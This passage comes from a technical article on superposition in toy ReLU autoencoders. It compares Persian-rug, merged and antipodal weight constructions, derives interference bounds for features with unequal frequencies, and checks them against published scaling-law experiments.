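In the large networks from 2024, the off-diagonal entries look random even though all features are interchangeable in the data. A possible explanation is frustration, a concept from physics. A system is frustrated if no arrangement minimises the energy of all its parts at once.

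The usual example has three small magnets at the corners of a triangle. Each can point up or down, and each pair has a lower energy when its magnets point in opposite directions. Two of the magnets can point in opposite directions, but the third always matches one of them. On a large triangular lattice, the number of arrangements with the lowest total energy grows exponentially with the number of magnets, and most of these arrangements look disordered.

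The toy model has a similar conflict. For inputs with one active feature, any two features interfere harmlessly if their overlap is zero or negative. With more than 2d features, some pairs must have positive overlap. The features are identical, so the data do not determine which pairs. Training arrives at an arbitrary set of them, and different sets give different matrices with nearly the same loss.

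A calculation shows how many equally good choices there are. In the limit of many features, the best symmetric W is a multiple of a projection with equal diagonal entries. The projections onto d-dimensional subspaces form a family with d(n − d) free parameters, and making the diagonal entries equal uses up n − 1 of them. That leaves

d(n − d) − n + 1.

For n = 8,192 and d = 819, this is about six million, so the matrix of a large network can vary in a great many ways without changing σ. For the antipodal pair and for three directions at 120 degrees, it is zero, so these figures are rigid.

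The frustration account is preliminary. The count of free parameters explains why many different matrices have the same loss, but not which of them training reaches. The family contains highly ordered members such as the Persian rug, so minimising the interference doesn't require disorder. The triangular lattice likewise has some lowest-energy arrangements with regular stripes. Training starts from random weights and presumably reaches disordered members because they are far more common.

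### A random rotation or the identity

*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* proves how the randomness of the initial weights persists through training in a one-bit autoencoder, which keeps only the sign of each hidden number. In the main theorem, the decoder is linear, the active features have Gaussian strengths and the encoder starts with random Gaussian entries. The limit is the same as in the toy model.

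Any matrix can be written as a rotation or reflection, a stretching along perpendicular axes, and a second rotation or reflection. By the theorem, gradient descent hardly changes the rotations and makes all the stretching factors equal. The trained encoder therefore keeps its random initial orientation. Its rows become perpendicular and equally long, and the decoder becomes proportional to the encoder's transpose, so the product of the two is a multiple of a projection. This form minimises interference in the toy model. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the toy model, because that model has no sign function in its encoder and has a ReLU at its output. It does show that training can produce the right statistics while the details depend on the random initialisation.

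Other distributions of feature strengths can give a different outcome. In one experiment, each of 200 features was either inactive, with value zero, or took one of two opposite values, and the hidden layer also had 200 numbers. When fewer than about 64 per cent of the features were active, gradient descent reached a random rotation, which mixes all the features in every hidden number. When more were active, each hidden number carried one feature, so the learned matrix was the identity apart from the order and signs of the hidden numbers.

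When each feature has variance 1 and is active with probability p, the loss per feature is 1 − 2r/π for a random rotation and 1 − rp for the identity. The identity is therefore better when p exceeds 2/π ≈ 0.64, which is where the solution switched in the experiment. The researchers conjecture that gradient descent in general reaches whichever of the two has the lower loss. Adding a nonlinear function after the decoder moves the switch only slightly, to about 0.67.

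When r is below 1, the identity solution stores some features and drops the rest, although the data do not distinguish them. Whether identical features are treated equally depends on p, as in the networks of Guo and colleagues. In both settings, sparser data lead to equal treatment at the same width.

### Stopping too early

In this experiment, the loss fell in steps as the network approached the identity. At p = 0.8, it dropped quickly to the value for a random rotation, stayed there for a while, then fell to the lower value for the identity. The plateau lasted longer when p was closer to the switch. A symmetric, random-looking network can therefore be an intermediate stage of training.

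Cowsik and colleagues stopped training when the average loss did not fall from one set of 100 batches to the next, which soon happens by chance on a plateau. They intended the rule to ensure that training had finished, but it can't distinguish a plateau from a minimum. Nothing in their results indicates that their networks stopped on a plateau, but the match with the rug doesn't rule this out, because a plateau at the loss of the symmetric solution would produce the same match.

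The rule is also less strict for small, sparse networks, whose loss fluctuates more between batches. At p = 0.01, the difference between successive averages fluctuates by about 0.6 per cent of the loss when n = 128, but by less than 0.1 per cent when n = 8,192 (a rough estimate, not from the paper). Small networks therefore tend to stop training while they are still improving at a rate at which a large network would continue. Part of their asymmetry at small p may come from incomplete training.

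*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives a clear example of this problem. In a sweep over networks with 20 hidden dimensions and equally important features, some had only 20 features, so every feature could have its own dimension and superposition had no benefit. After 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of the features in these networks still appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and about 82 per cent at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero. Each batch contains few examples of a sparse feature, so networks with the sparsest features need the longest training.

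## Weights with the same summary numbers and different losses

The formula for the Persian rug works for any set S of d Hadamard columns, and every choice gives the same diagonal and the same interference variance. Cowsik and colleagues pick S at random. At r = ½, two very regular choices of S give networks with the same a, b and σ as a random choice but very different losses. One network's loss is no lower than a linear network's, and the other's is lower than the symmetric solution's. The 2024 paper does not include any of the calculations below.

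### Two regular rugs

Let d = n/2 and write the column numbers in binary, as before. The lower half of the columns, 0 to n/2 − 1, start with 0, and the upper half start with 1. The overlap of features i and j is g(i XOR j), where g(t) is the average of H_tk over the columns k in S. g is easy to compute when S is one of the two halves.

1. Suppose t has a 1 somewhere after its first digit. Changing that digit in k reverses the sign of H_tk and leaves k in the same half. The columns therefore cancel in pairs, and g(t) = 0.
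2. Apart from t = 0, that leaves only t = n/2, whose first digit is 1 and whose other digits are 0. Here H_tk is +1 for every k in the lower half and −1 for every k in the upper half.

So each feature overlaps only with its partner, the feature whose number differs from its own by n/2. If S is the lower half, the overlap is +1 and the two features have the same direction. If S is the upper half, the overlap is −1 and they form an antipodal pair. For n = 8 and d = 4, both matrices have the following form, with ε = +1 for S = {0, 1, 2, 3} and ε = −1 for S = {4, 5, 6, 7}.

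| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ε | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ε | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ε |
| **4** | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **7** | 0 | 0 | 0 | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

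The squared off-diagonal entries in each row add up to n/d − 1 = 1. Both rugs, and a rug with a random S, therefore have σ² = v, the smallest possible value at r = ½.

### The losses at equal a, b and σ

If a feature has strength x₁ and its partner has strength x₂, the interference at the feature's output is x₂ in the merged rug, with mean p/2, and −x₂ in the antipodal rug, with mean −p/2. The mean is also −p/2 in a random rug without column 0. If a = 1 and the bias is −p in the merged rug and zero in the other two, the mean-corrected bias b is −p/2 in all three. The rugs then have the same three summary numbers. Their losses per feature at p = 0.01 are as follows.

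- **Merged:** The output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − p). Whenever only the partner is active, nearly its whole strength appears at the wrong output, so the loss is close to p/3. The exact value is about 3.2 × 10⁻³.
- **Random S, large n:** The Gaussian loss formula with σ = 0.058 and b = −0.005 gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³, almost all of it from inactive features.
- **Antipodal:** The output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the loss is p²/6, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

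The first and last losses differ by a factor of almost 200.

The antipodal loss is the one found earlier for two features in one dimension, now counted per feature. The only errors occur when both are active, and each then equals the smaller of the two strengths. The smaller of two uniform numbers exceeds z with probability (1 − z)², so its mean square is

∫ 2z(1 − z)² dz = 1/6, for z from 0 to 1.

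Both features are active with probability p², which gives a loss of p²/6 per feature. Shi and colleagues do the same calculation for features that are either on or off and get 2p² for the pair, or p² per feature. This is six times as large because two active features of equal strength cancel completely.

### The losses at the best a and b

The comparison is fairer if each rug has its own best a and b. For the antipodal rug, adjusting them lowers the loss only by an amount of order p³.

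In the merged rug, both outputs receive the same sum x₁ + x₂. By symmetry, the best estimate of either strength from this sum is half of it, and the network computes exactly that with a = ½ and b = 0. The error is (x₁ − x₂)/2, with mean square

(v + v)/4 = v/2 = p/6 − p²/8.

This is the loss of the best linear network at r = ½. Even compressed sensing would not help, because the hidden vector contains only the sums of the pairs.

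For a random S, the interference is Gaussian in the limit of many features, so the earlier lower bound applies. For small σ, the bound is about pσ², which is close to p²/3, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ at p = 0.01. The exact minimum is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, because strengths near 0 or 1 are slightly easier to estimate. The best ReLU loss is 9.4 × 10⁻⁵.

| Choice of S at r = ½ | Λ | Loss for small p | Loss at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
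| Lower half: merged pairs | 1 | p/6 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Random, large n | near 0 | at least about p²/3 | at least 3 × 10⁻⁵ (ReLU: 9.4 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Upper half: antipodal pairs | 1 | p²/6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The antipodal rug has less than a fifth of the random rug's loss, and this ratio shrinks further as p falls, because the antipodal rug needs no threshold and so avoids the factor of log(1/p). Its loss is also below the lower bound for a decoder that is given the set of active features, a bound that assumes Gaussian interference.

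The merged rug is easy to build by mistake. If d is a power of two and someone builds a rug from the first d columns instead of a random set, the features fall into groups of n/d, and each group shares one direction. The interference variance is still minimal, but the loss is (1 − r)v, which equals the linear baseline.

### Which condition fails

In the merged and antipodal rugs, all the interference in each row comes from a single entry, so Λ = 1 at every n and the central limit theorem does not apply. All the other conditions hold. The diagonals, biases, row sums and sums of squares are the same in every row, and the relabellings i → i XOR c still map any feature to any other.

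With p = 0.01, the interference in these two rugs is zero in 99 per cent of inputs and large in the rest. The variance and Λ are the same for both rugs because the variance ignores the sign of the interference and Λ uses absolute values. The skewness depends on the sign, and is about +13 for the merged rug, −13 for the antipodal one and zero for a Gaussian. The sign affects the loss because the ReLU removes negative interference at inactive outputs.

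Skewness doesn't determine the loss either, as the remaining rugs with n = 8 and d = 4 show. There are 70 ways to choose four columns out of eight. Seven give merged pairs, seven give antipodal pairs, and the other 56 give four overlaps of ½ or −½ in every row, so that Λ = ½. The earlier example, S = {1, 2, 3, 4}, is one of these 56, with one overlap of +½ and three of −½ in each row. A large network can consist of many separate copies of this block, if S contains every column whose last three binary digits form 1, 2, 3 or 4.

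When p is very small, inputs with one active feature determine the loss of such a network. Let u be the strength of that feature and t = −b/a the threshold. The feature's own output is a ReLU(u − t). One other output receives u/2 and produces a ReLU(u/2 − t), and the rest produce nothing. The loss per feature is therefore about

p × (E[(u − a ReLU(u − t))²] + a² E[ReLU(u/2 − t)²]).

This is again a quadratic in a, and at the best a it equals

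p × (1/3 − N²/D), where
N = 1/3 − t/2 + t³/6,
D = (1 − t)³/3 + (2/3)(½ − t)³,

for t between 0 and ½. The minimum is about 0.038p, at t ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 1.5. At p = 0.01, with a small allowance for inputs with two active features, the loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. That is four times the loss of a random rug, although the skewness is negative (about −3). The single positive overlap does the damage. It is too large for a cheap threshold to remove, and it produces a false signal whenever the neighbouring feature is active.

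So the loss formula holds for typical weights but can fail for exceptional ones with the same a, b and σ. Among rugs, the exceptions quickly become rare as n grows. With n = 256 and d = 128, there are about 6 × 10⁷⁵ choices of S, and only 510 of them give merged or antipodal pairs. A random choice almost certainly won't be one of these, but gradient descent lowers the loss, so training could in principle find the rare weights that have a lower loss.

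### Antipodal pairs at stronger compression

Below r = ½, separate antipodal pairs can't hold all the features, but every feature can still have an exact opposite if the pairs overlap. One can build such a rug by choosing the d columns of S at random from the upper half only.

1. Every column in S has a first digit of 1, so g(n/2) = −1, and each feature is opposite its partner.
2. The squared off-diagonal entries in a row add up to 1/r − 1, as in every rug. The partner accounts for 1, which leaves 1/r − 2 for all the others. These overlaps are small and numerous, so their contribution is nearly Gaussian.
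3. If an active feature's partner is inactive, its interference variance is v(1/r − 2), or about (p/3)(1/r − 2).
4. With probability p the partner is active too, which adds a mean squared error of about 1/6.

Without a threshold, and for small σ, active features therefore add about

p × [(p/3)(1/r − 2) + p/6] = (p²/3)(1/r − 3/2)

to the loss per feature, compared with (p²/3)(1/r − 1) for an ordinary random rug. The difference is p²/6 at every r, while the loss itself grows as r falls. As a fraction of the loss, the gain is

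r / (2(1 − r)),

which is 50 per cent at r = ½, 17 per cent at r = ¼ and 6 per cent at r = 0.1. It vanishes as r goes to zero.

Including the threshold makes the gain somewhat larger. An inactive output receives only negative interference from its partner, so the threshold has to suppress a variance of v(1/r − 2) instead of v(1/r − 1). When σ is small, this at most doubles the fraction, which still goes to zero as r does.

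These pairs are easy to miss when measuring Λ, because a small value may not be tending to zero. As n grows, Λ for this rug tends to (1/r − 1)^(−3/2), which is 1 at r = ½ but only 0.04 at r = 0.1. For n = 8,192 and r = 0.1, Λ is about 0.05 for this rug and 0.02 for an ordinary random rug, for which Λ tends to zero as n grows.

Other regular rugs exist above r = ½. With n = 4 and S = {1, 2, 3}, every overlap is −1/3 and the four features form a tetrahedron, one of the shapes in the 2022 networks. To leading order in p, the tetrahedron's loss per feature is 5p²/54, while Gaussian interference at the same r = ¾ gives at least p²/9.

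### What "optimal" can mean

Cowsik and colleagues conclude from the match between trained networks and rugs that "the trained models learn the optimal symmetric algorithm". This claim depends on the definition of symmetric. Their definition of statistical permutation symmetry includes Gaussian interference, and the claim is correct among networks with that property because the rug has the smallest possible σ.

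If symmetry only means that all features are treated alike, the claim is false at r = ½. The antipodal rug treats them exactly alike and has a lower loss at every n. Its advantage extends beyond extreme sparsity. At p = 0.1 and r = ½, in the middle of the paper's range, the antipodal loss is 0.0017, while with Gaussian interference no function of a single sum could achieve a loss below 0.0021, even if it were also given which features were active. The antipodal rug may not be optimal either, since no proof rules out a better set of weights.

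Comparing the losses of trained networks only with those of random rugs couldn't have revealed the problem. At p = 0.01 and r = ½, the random rug's loss is 2.8 per cent of v and the antipodal rug's is 0.5 per cent, and on a linear scale from zero to v both would look close to zero. In the trained networks with n = 8,192, Λ is small across the whole grid, so at r = ½ these networks can't consist of antipodal pairs. If their loss does match the random rug's there, training has stopped at a solution with several times the loss of the antipodal rug, which can be written down by hand.

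Small networks do learn antipodal pairs, such as those on the plateau at ½ that Elhage and colleagues observed. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also describes them in ReLU autoencoders trained on 12 features. The pairs appear once the hidden layer has six dimensions (r = ½), and separate perpendicular directions replace them as the width approaches 12. The features in that experiment were correlated, so it isn't a direct test of the symmetric case.

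Training also benefits from the sign of the interference in larger networks, but less strongly. Guo and colleagues trained a version of the model in which all feature directions must have the same length. The variance of the overlaps was at its theoretical minimum in every setting they tested, so only a change in the shape of the interference distribution could lower the loss further. They estimated this shape by drawing overlaps at random from the trained network, multiplying them by random feature strengths and adding them up. With 10,000 features and 10 active at once, the distribution was close to Gaussian in narrow networks and negatively skewed in wide ones. Its upper tail was thinner than a Gaussian's, so less interference exceeded the threshold. Using this distribution in the loss formula reproduced the trained loss, which the Gaussian had overestimated.

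### A defence of the symmetric solution

Large trained networks do seem to have nearly Gaussian interference, and the 2024 solution is optimal for such networks. It is also nearly right when compression is strong, which is where superposition matters most. In that case, the known improvement from antipodal pairs is only a few per cent, and the skewness that Guo and colleagues measured disappears as r goes to zero.

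The reply holds only above some value of r, because a network that is too narrow does better by ignoring some features. In the experiment of Guo and colleagues with p = 0.005, networks with at least about 350 dimensions (r = 0.035) represented all features. By the formula above, antipodal partners would reduce the error on active features by only about 2 per cent at that width. So for sparse data, the Gaussian solution should be close to the best one known over a fairly wide range of r, from a few hundredths to perhaps a tenth.

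Low overlaps can also be an advantage in themselves if the aim is instead to identify exactly which features are on. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026), which describes the 2024 analysis as heuristic, studies this problem for features that are either on or off. It proves that the ReLU's output identifies the active features with high probability when the feature directions nearly form a tight frame and the largest overlap is small, for up to order d/log n active features on average. The merged and antipodal rugs are exactly tight frames, but their largest overlap is 1 in absolute value, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

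This second condition reverses the ranking. With n = 8,192, r = ½, p = 0.01 and on/off features, the antipodal rug has 4,096 pairs, and both features in a given pair are on with probability 0.0001. At least one pair therefore cancels in about a third of inputs, and the network misses both active features in that pair. In a random rug, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it must reach five standard deviations to push an output across a threshold of ½. Under the Gaussian approximation, that happens to at least one of the 8,192 outputs in less than 1 per cent of inputs. The antipodal rug's complete errors are rare enough to add little to a mean over all features, but any one of them is a failure when recovery must be exact.

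## Features with unequal frequencies

So far, every feature has had the same probability p of being active. In language, frequencies differ enormously: commas turn up in most sentences, and the name of a particular village in almost none. If feature i is active with its own probability p_i, swapping the labels of a common and a rare feature changes the problem, so the best network need not treat the two alike. The reduction still works with separate numbers for separate outputs, and the proof of the least possible interference needs only one change. The new bound depends mainly on the mean number of active features,

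K = Σ p_i.

Cowsik and colleagues treat only equal frequencies, so the derivations below are not in their paper.

### Three numbers for each class

Output i now has its own diagonal entry, bias and interference:

output i = ReLU(a_i(x_i + ν_i) + b_i), with σ_i² = (1/a_i²) Σ v_j W_ij²,

where the sum runs over every j except i, and v_j = p_j/3 − p_j²/4 is the variance of feature j. If ν_i is Gaussian, the expected error at output i follows from the earlier loss formula with p_i, a_i, b_i and σ_i in place of p, a, b and σ. The total loss is the sum over outputs.

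There are now 3n numbers to choose instead of three: a_i, b_i and σ_i for each output i. Most of them are easy to choose. Multiplying row i of the decoder by a constant changes a_i but not σ_i, and b_i can be set freely. Once the σ_i are fixed, we can therefore optimise a_i and b_i separately for each output. The outputs share the same d dimensions, so the only trade-off between them is in the σ_i.

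A few numbers are again enough to describe the network if the features fall into a few large classes, each with a single frequency. Relabelling the features within a class doesn't change the problem, so we can look for networks with statistical permutation symmetry inside each class. All rows of a class then share a, b and σ, so six numbers describe a network with two classes. This description becomes exact only if every class grows in proportion to n. As with equal frequencies, training could still break the symmetry inside a class, for instance if the network is too narrow to represent all the features in it.

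### The bound on weighted interference

The equal-frequency proof used the trace and rank of W. It generalises if we first weight the entries of W by frequency. We divide each row by its diagonal entry, so that W_ii = 1, and assume the p_i are small, so that v_j is about p_j/3.

1. Define M_ij = √p_i W_ij √p_j. Multiplying rows and columns by constants cannot raise the rank, so M has rank at most d.
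2. The diagonal entries of M are the p_i, and its trace is K.
3. By the same argument as before, a matrix with trace K and rank at most d has squared entries that add up to at least K²/d.
4. The diagonal contributes Σ p_i² to this sum. The rest is the sum of p_i p_j W_ij² over all pairs with i ≠ j, which equals 3 Σ p_i σ_i².

Therefore

Σ p_i σ_i² ≥ (K²/d − Σ p_i²)/3.

When all frequencies are equal, this reduces to the earlier bound for small p. Replacing every p_i/3 with v_i makes it exact at any sparsity. Frequency is the natural weight because feature i is active with probability p_i, and its error when active is of order σ_i².

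The two sides are equal when M is K/d times a perpendicular projection. In terms of feature directions, W_ij is then the dot product of unit vectors w_i and w_j that satisfy

Σ p_i w_i w_iᵀ = (K/d) I.

This is an isotropy condition: the hidden vector varies by the same amount in every direction. The directions themselves need not be spread evenly, since a common feature counts for more in the sum than a rare one. Multiplying the condition by w_i from both sides shows that the sum of p_j (w_i · w_j)² over all j, including i, is K/d. Feature i contributes p_i to this sum and does not interfere with itself, so

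σ_i² = (K/d − p_i)/3.

If all the p_i are well below K/d, every feature has nearly the same interference, about K/(3d), whether it is common or rare.

### Shares of the hidden dimensions

A variance cannot be negative, so this solution requires every p_i to be at most K/d. The reason is clearer in terms of leverage, feature i's share h_i of the d hidden dimensions. With the encoder's columns weighted by √v_i, the result of Borobia and colleagues becomes σ_i² = v_i(1/h_i − 1). The isotropic solution corresponds to

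h_i = p_i d/K,

so each feature's share is proportional to its frequency. A feature with p_i = 3K/d would call for three dimensions, but one dimension already removes all its interference.

Conversely, if no p_i exceeds K/d, the isotropic solution exists. This is because, by the Schur–Horn theorem, any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to d can be the diagonal of a projection onto d dimensions.

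When some features are too frequent, the minimum can be built one feature at a time. The most frequent feature gets its own dimension, perpendicular to all the other directions, and is removed from the problem. The limit for the next feature is then (K − p_1)/(d − 1), which is lower than K/d. This step repeats until the most frequent remaining feature is within the limit. The remaining features are then arranged isotropically in the remaining dimensions.

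In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe a related pattern in a toy model with a quadratic activation. Sufficiently important features get whole dimensions, moderately important features share dimensions, and the least important features get none. The interference bound alone never gives a feature a share of zero. In the ReLU model, features drop out only because of the threshold.

### An example with two classes

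Suppose, for example, that a model has 1,000 hidden dimensions and 10,000 features, of which 2,000 are common (p = 0.04 each) and 8,000 are rare (p = 0.0025 each). On average, 80 common and 20 rare features are active, so K = 100 and K/d = 0.1. Both frequencies are below the limit.

Two Persian rugs side by side reach the bound. One uses 800 dimensions for the common features and the other uses 200 for the rare ones, matching the ratio of active common features to active rare ones. (The rug requires class sizes that are powers of two, so a real construction would adjust the numbers slightly.) The rugs have compression ratios of 0.4 and 0.025, so their interference variances, (p/3)(1/r − 1), are 0.02 and 0.0325. The formula (K/d − p_i)/3 gives the same values.

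The table adds the best a and b for each class from the Gaussian loss formula. The threshold is −b/a.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Frequency p_i | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Share of a dimension, h_i | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Interference σ_i | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Best threshold | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Best diagonal entry a_i | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Loss as a fraction of v_i | 16% | 41% |
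| Total loss of the class | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The total loss is 6.7. A single rug that doesn't depend on the frequencies would give every output an interference variance of about 0.03. This is slightly better for the rare features but much worse for the common ones, and the total loss would be 8.6. With 10,000 equally frequent features and the same K, the total loss is 10.0. So at a given level of activity, unequal frequencies make the problem easier.

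### Thresholds and dropped features

The rare features have only a little more interference than the common ones, but the network reconstructs them much worse relative to their own variance. A rare feature is inactive almost all the time, so even occasional false signals would add more error than reconstructing the feature removes, and its threshold has to be higher. The best threshold, in units of σ_i, grows roughly as √(2 log(1/p_i)). In the example, it is 1.75 for the common class and 2.75 for the rare one. Without interference, half of the active rare features would produce no output.

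The higher threshold also affects the best way to divide dimensions among features. If the loss of feature i is c_i p_i σ_i², its best share is proportional to p_i √c_i instead of p_i. For small σ, √c_i changes by a factor of only 1.6 between frequencies of one in a hundred and one in a million, so dividing dimensions in proportion to frequency is close to optimal.

To decide whether a feature is worth storing at all, we can compare what it costs with what it saves. Ignoring feature i adds about p_i/3 to the loss. Storing it adds its own error, about c_i p_i K/(3d), and also raises the interference at all the other outputs, which adds about c̄ p_i K/(3d), where c̄ is the average of the other features' c, weighted by frequency. All three terms are proportional to p_i, which cancels. The network should store the feature if

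(K/d)(c_i + c̄) < 1.

Storing a rare feature therefore lowers the loss only a little, but it also does little harm. Its frequency matters only through c_i, which grows with log(1/p_i). In the two-class example, ignoring all the rare features would lower the loss of the common ones from 4.0 to 2.6 but raise the loss of the rare ones from 2.7 to 6.7. The threshold must stay below 1, the greatest possible strength, so as a very rough cutoff, features with p_i below exp(−3d/(2K)), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ here, are not worth storing.

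Guo and colleagues tested unequal frequencies in trained networks, with p_i proportional to a power of the feature's rank. As they widened the hidden layer, the network began to represent features roughly in order from most to least frequent. With a steeper power law at the same K, the network needed a wider hidden layer to represent every feature, and the loss was lower. Both effects agree with the calculation, since a steeper law makes the last features rarer and increases Σ p_i², which has a minus sign in the bound.

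Their networks had tied weights, which rule out the best W when frequencies are unequal. With equal frequencies, the best W is symmetric, so tying the weights doesn't increase the loss. With unequal frequencies, each row of the best W has its own scale factor a_i, and W is no longer symmetric. In a tied network, a_i is the squared length of the feature's direction. Lengthening a rare feature's direction to strengthen its output therefore also strengthens its leaks into every other output.

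### When a few features dominate

The loss formula also assumes Gaussian interference, which can fail when some features are very frequent. If one feature accounts for a fixed fraction s of the interference variance at an output, it adds at least s^(3/2) to the ratio in the Lyapunov condition, so the ratio cannot tend to zero as n grows. The statistic Λ may not reveal this because it uses only the weights, and the entries in a row can be similar in size even when one feature is active a thousand times as often as the rest. For unequal frequencies, Λ should use √v_j W_ij in place of W_ij.

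Suppose that p_i is proportional to 1/i^1.5. The sum of these terms converges to 2.6 times the first, so feature 1 accounts for 38 per cent of all activity. If feature 1 overlaps the other features as much as they overlap each other, the interference at a typical output has two distinct states, with more noise when feature 1 is active, and no single σ describes both.

Giving the most frequent features their own dimensions removes their interference, but the remaining interference still isn't Gaussian. A probability cannot exceed 1, so K cannot exceed 2.6 in this example, even with infinitely many features. With K = 1 and d = 1,000, the recipe above gives whole dimensions to about 333 features. The mean number of active features among the others is then about 0.04, so none of them is active in 96 per cent of inputs. In most of the remaining inputs exactly one is active, and the interference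 is a single term. The bound still holds, because its proof uses only variances and ranks, but the loss is no longer a fixed multiple of p_i σ_i².

### A test with trained networks

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) report the most extensive experiments with unequal frequencies. They wanted to explain neural scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. Their toy model has tied weights and feature strengths between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, which multiplies all variances by four and leaves the exponents unchanged. In most runs, K = 1. In the smaller networks, n = 1,000, d ranges from 10 to 100, and p_i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α between 0 and 2.

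A term added to each training step controlled the degree of superposition. The term was either weight decay, which shrinks all the feature directions, or weight growth, which pushes their lengths towards 1.

With strong enough decay, the network keeps roughly the d most frequent features and ignores the rest, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. The loss is then the total frequency of the ignored features times 4/3, the mean square strength of an active feature. For α above 1, this total falls as d^(−(α−1)), so the loss should too, and it did in the networks with the least superposition. The loss didn't follow a power law when the feature frequencies didn't follow one.

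With weight growth, every feature gets a direction, and the loss behaves very differently. In networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, they fitted the loss with a power of 1/d for three frequency distributions. The exponents were

- 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall exponentially with rank,
- 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2,
- 0.89 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall linearly.

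They call this strong superposition and explain the exponent geometrically. The loss is roughly a weighted sum of squared overlaps, which average about 1/d for many directions in d dimensions.

For flat distributions, the bound gives the same result. If d is much smaller than n and no feature is too frequent, the Σ p_i² term is small, and the total weighted interference is at least about K²/(3d), which depends on the frequencies only through K. So we should expect the agreement across different distributions, as long as they are not too steep.

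At α = 1 and d = 63, Liu and colleagues found a loss roughly proportional to K, whereas the bound contains K². This is probably because K was small, between 1 and 7.5. When a single feature of strength u is active, it leaks about u/√d into each of the other outputs. A threshold of that order sets these outputs to zero but adds an error of order 1/d to the active one, so the total loss is proportional to K/d. The factor K² appears only when many features are active and their leaks add up. Guo and colleagues found a nearly quadratic dependence in networks with 10,000 equally frequent features that represented all of them. Both mechanisms give a loss proportional to 1/d, which may be why the exponent holds even in networks that are far from Gaussian.

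### Where the bound and the networks disagree

For steep power laws, the most frequent features exceed the limit K/d, and the minimum interference falls faster than 1/d. Suppose that p_i = C/i^α with α above 1 and that n is very large. If the first k features have their own dimensions, the total frequency of the rest is about C k^(1−α)/(α − 1). The recipe stops when the next feature's frequency equals this total divided by d − k:

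C k^(−α) = C k^(1−α) / ((α − 1)(d − k)), which gives k = d(α − 1)/α.

A fixed fraction of the dimensions therefore goes to individual features, for instance half of them at α = 2. The other features share d/α dimensions, and their mean number of active features, K′, falls as d^(1−α). Their weighted interference is of order K′²/d, which falls as

d^(−(2α−1)).

As the last section showed, K′ soon falls far below 1, so the estimate for one active feature at a time applies. The loss is then of order K′/d, with exponent α. If the loss stayed proportional to this interference, the ideal solution would instead have the exponent 2α − 1.

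Liu and colleagues summarise their measurements with the rule max{1, 2(α − 1)}. The next table compares this rule with the two estimates for their smaller networks. Both estimates come from applying the recipe at d = 10 and d = 100, with n = 1,000 and K = 1.

| α | Exponent of the interference bound | Exponent with one active feature at a time | Rule of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1 |
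| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 1.54 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.98 | 2 |

All three agree up to α = 0.5. The interference bound is noticeably steeper at α = 1 and far too steep beyond that. The estimate with one active feature is closer, but at α = 1.5 its loss still falls much faster than the rule allows. At α = 2, this estimate coincides with 2(α − 1), so results for the steepest law in the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

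The gap is clearer for the exponential distribution, where p_i is proportional to exp(−i/400). A network with more than 400 dimensions can then use all but 400 of them to represent one feature each. Between d = 512 and d = 1,024, the interference bound falls by a factor of 13 and the one-feature estimate by a factor of 3.6. The loss of the trained networks only about halved, based on a fitted exponent of 1.01.

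Liu and colleagues explain the exponent 2(α − 1) differently. At most d(d + 1)/2 directions in d dimensions can all overlap equally, so they suppose that about d²/2 frequent features have small overlaps and the others have larger ones. The total frequency of the features beyond rank d²/2 falls as d^(−2(α−1)). In their networks, the number of directions longer than 1 does follow d²/2, and the shorter directions, which belong to rarer features, have larger overlaps.

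But geometry doesn't force the network to squeeze features together. The limit of about d²/2 applies to equal overlaps, while interference depends on the average squared overlap, which can stay near 1/d for any number of features. Liu and colleagues also trained networks with d between 50 and 150, all wide enough for d²/2 to exceed n. For α above 1.5, the exponent still rose above 1, though less than the rule predicts. They describe their two groups as oversimplified and suspect that a feature's share of the angles shrinks continuously with its frequency, as it does in the isotropic solution. In their conference slides, they attribute the dependence on the data at steep power laws to directions that are no longer isotropic. In the ideal solution too, only the frequency-weighted sum is isotropic, and in the two-class example a fifth of the features occupy four fifths of the dimensions.

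It is unclear why the trained networks fall short of the ideal division. Weight growth doesn't rule out that division, because its directions have length 1. Training may stop at a worse arrangement, or the ReLU may add to the loss in a way that neither estimate includes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is an observation and that they have not solved the model.

### The exponent in language models

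Liu and colleagues compare the toy model with language models by treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature, so that n is the vocabulary size and d is the width of the model. Token frequencies followed a power law with α near 1 across four tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) and four collections of text. In the language models' final matrix, which turns the hidden vector into a score for each token, every token had a vector of appreciable length, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d.

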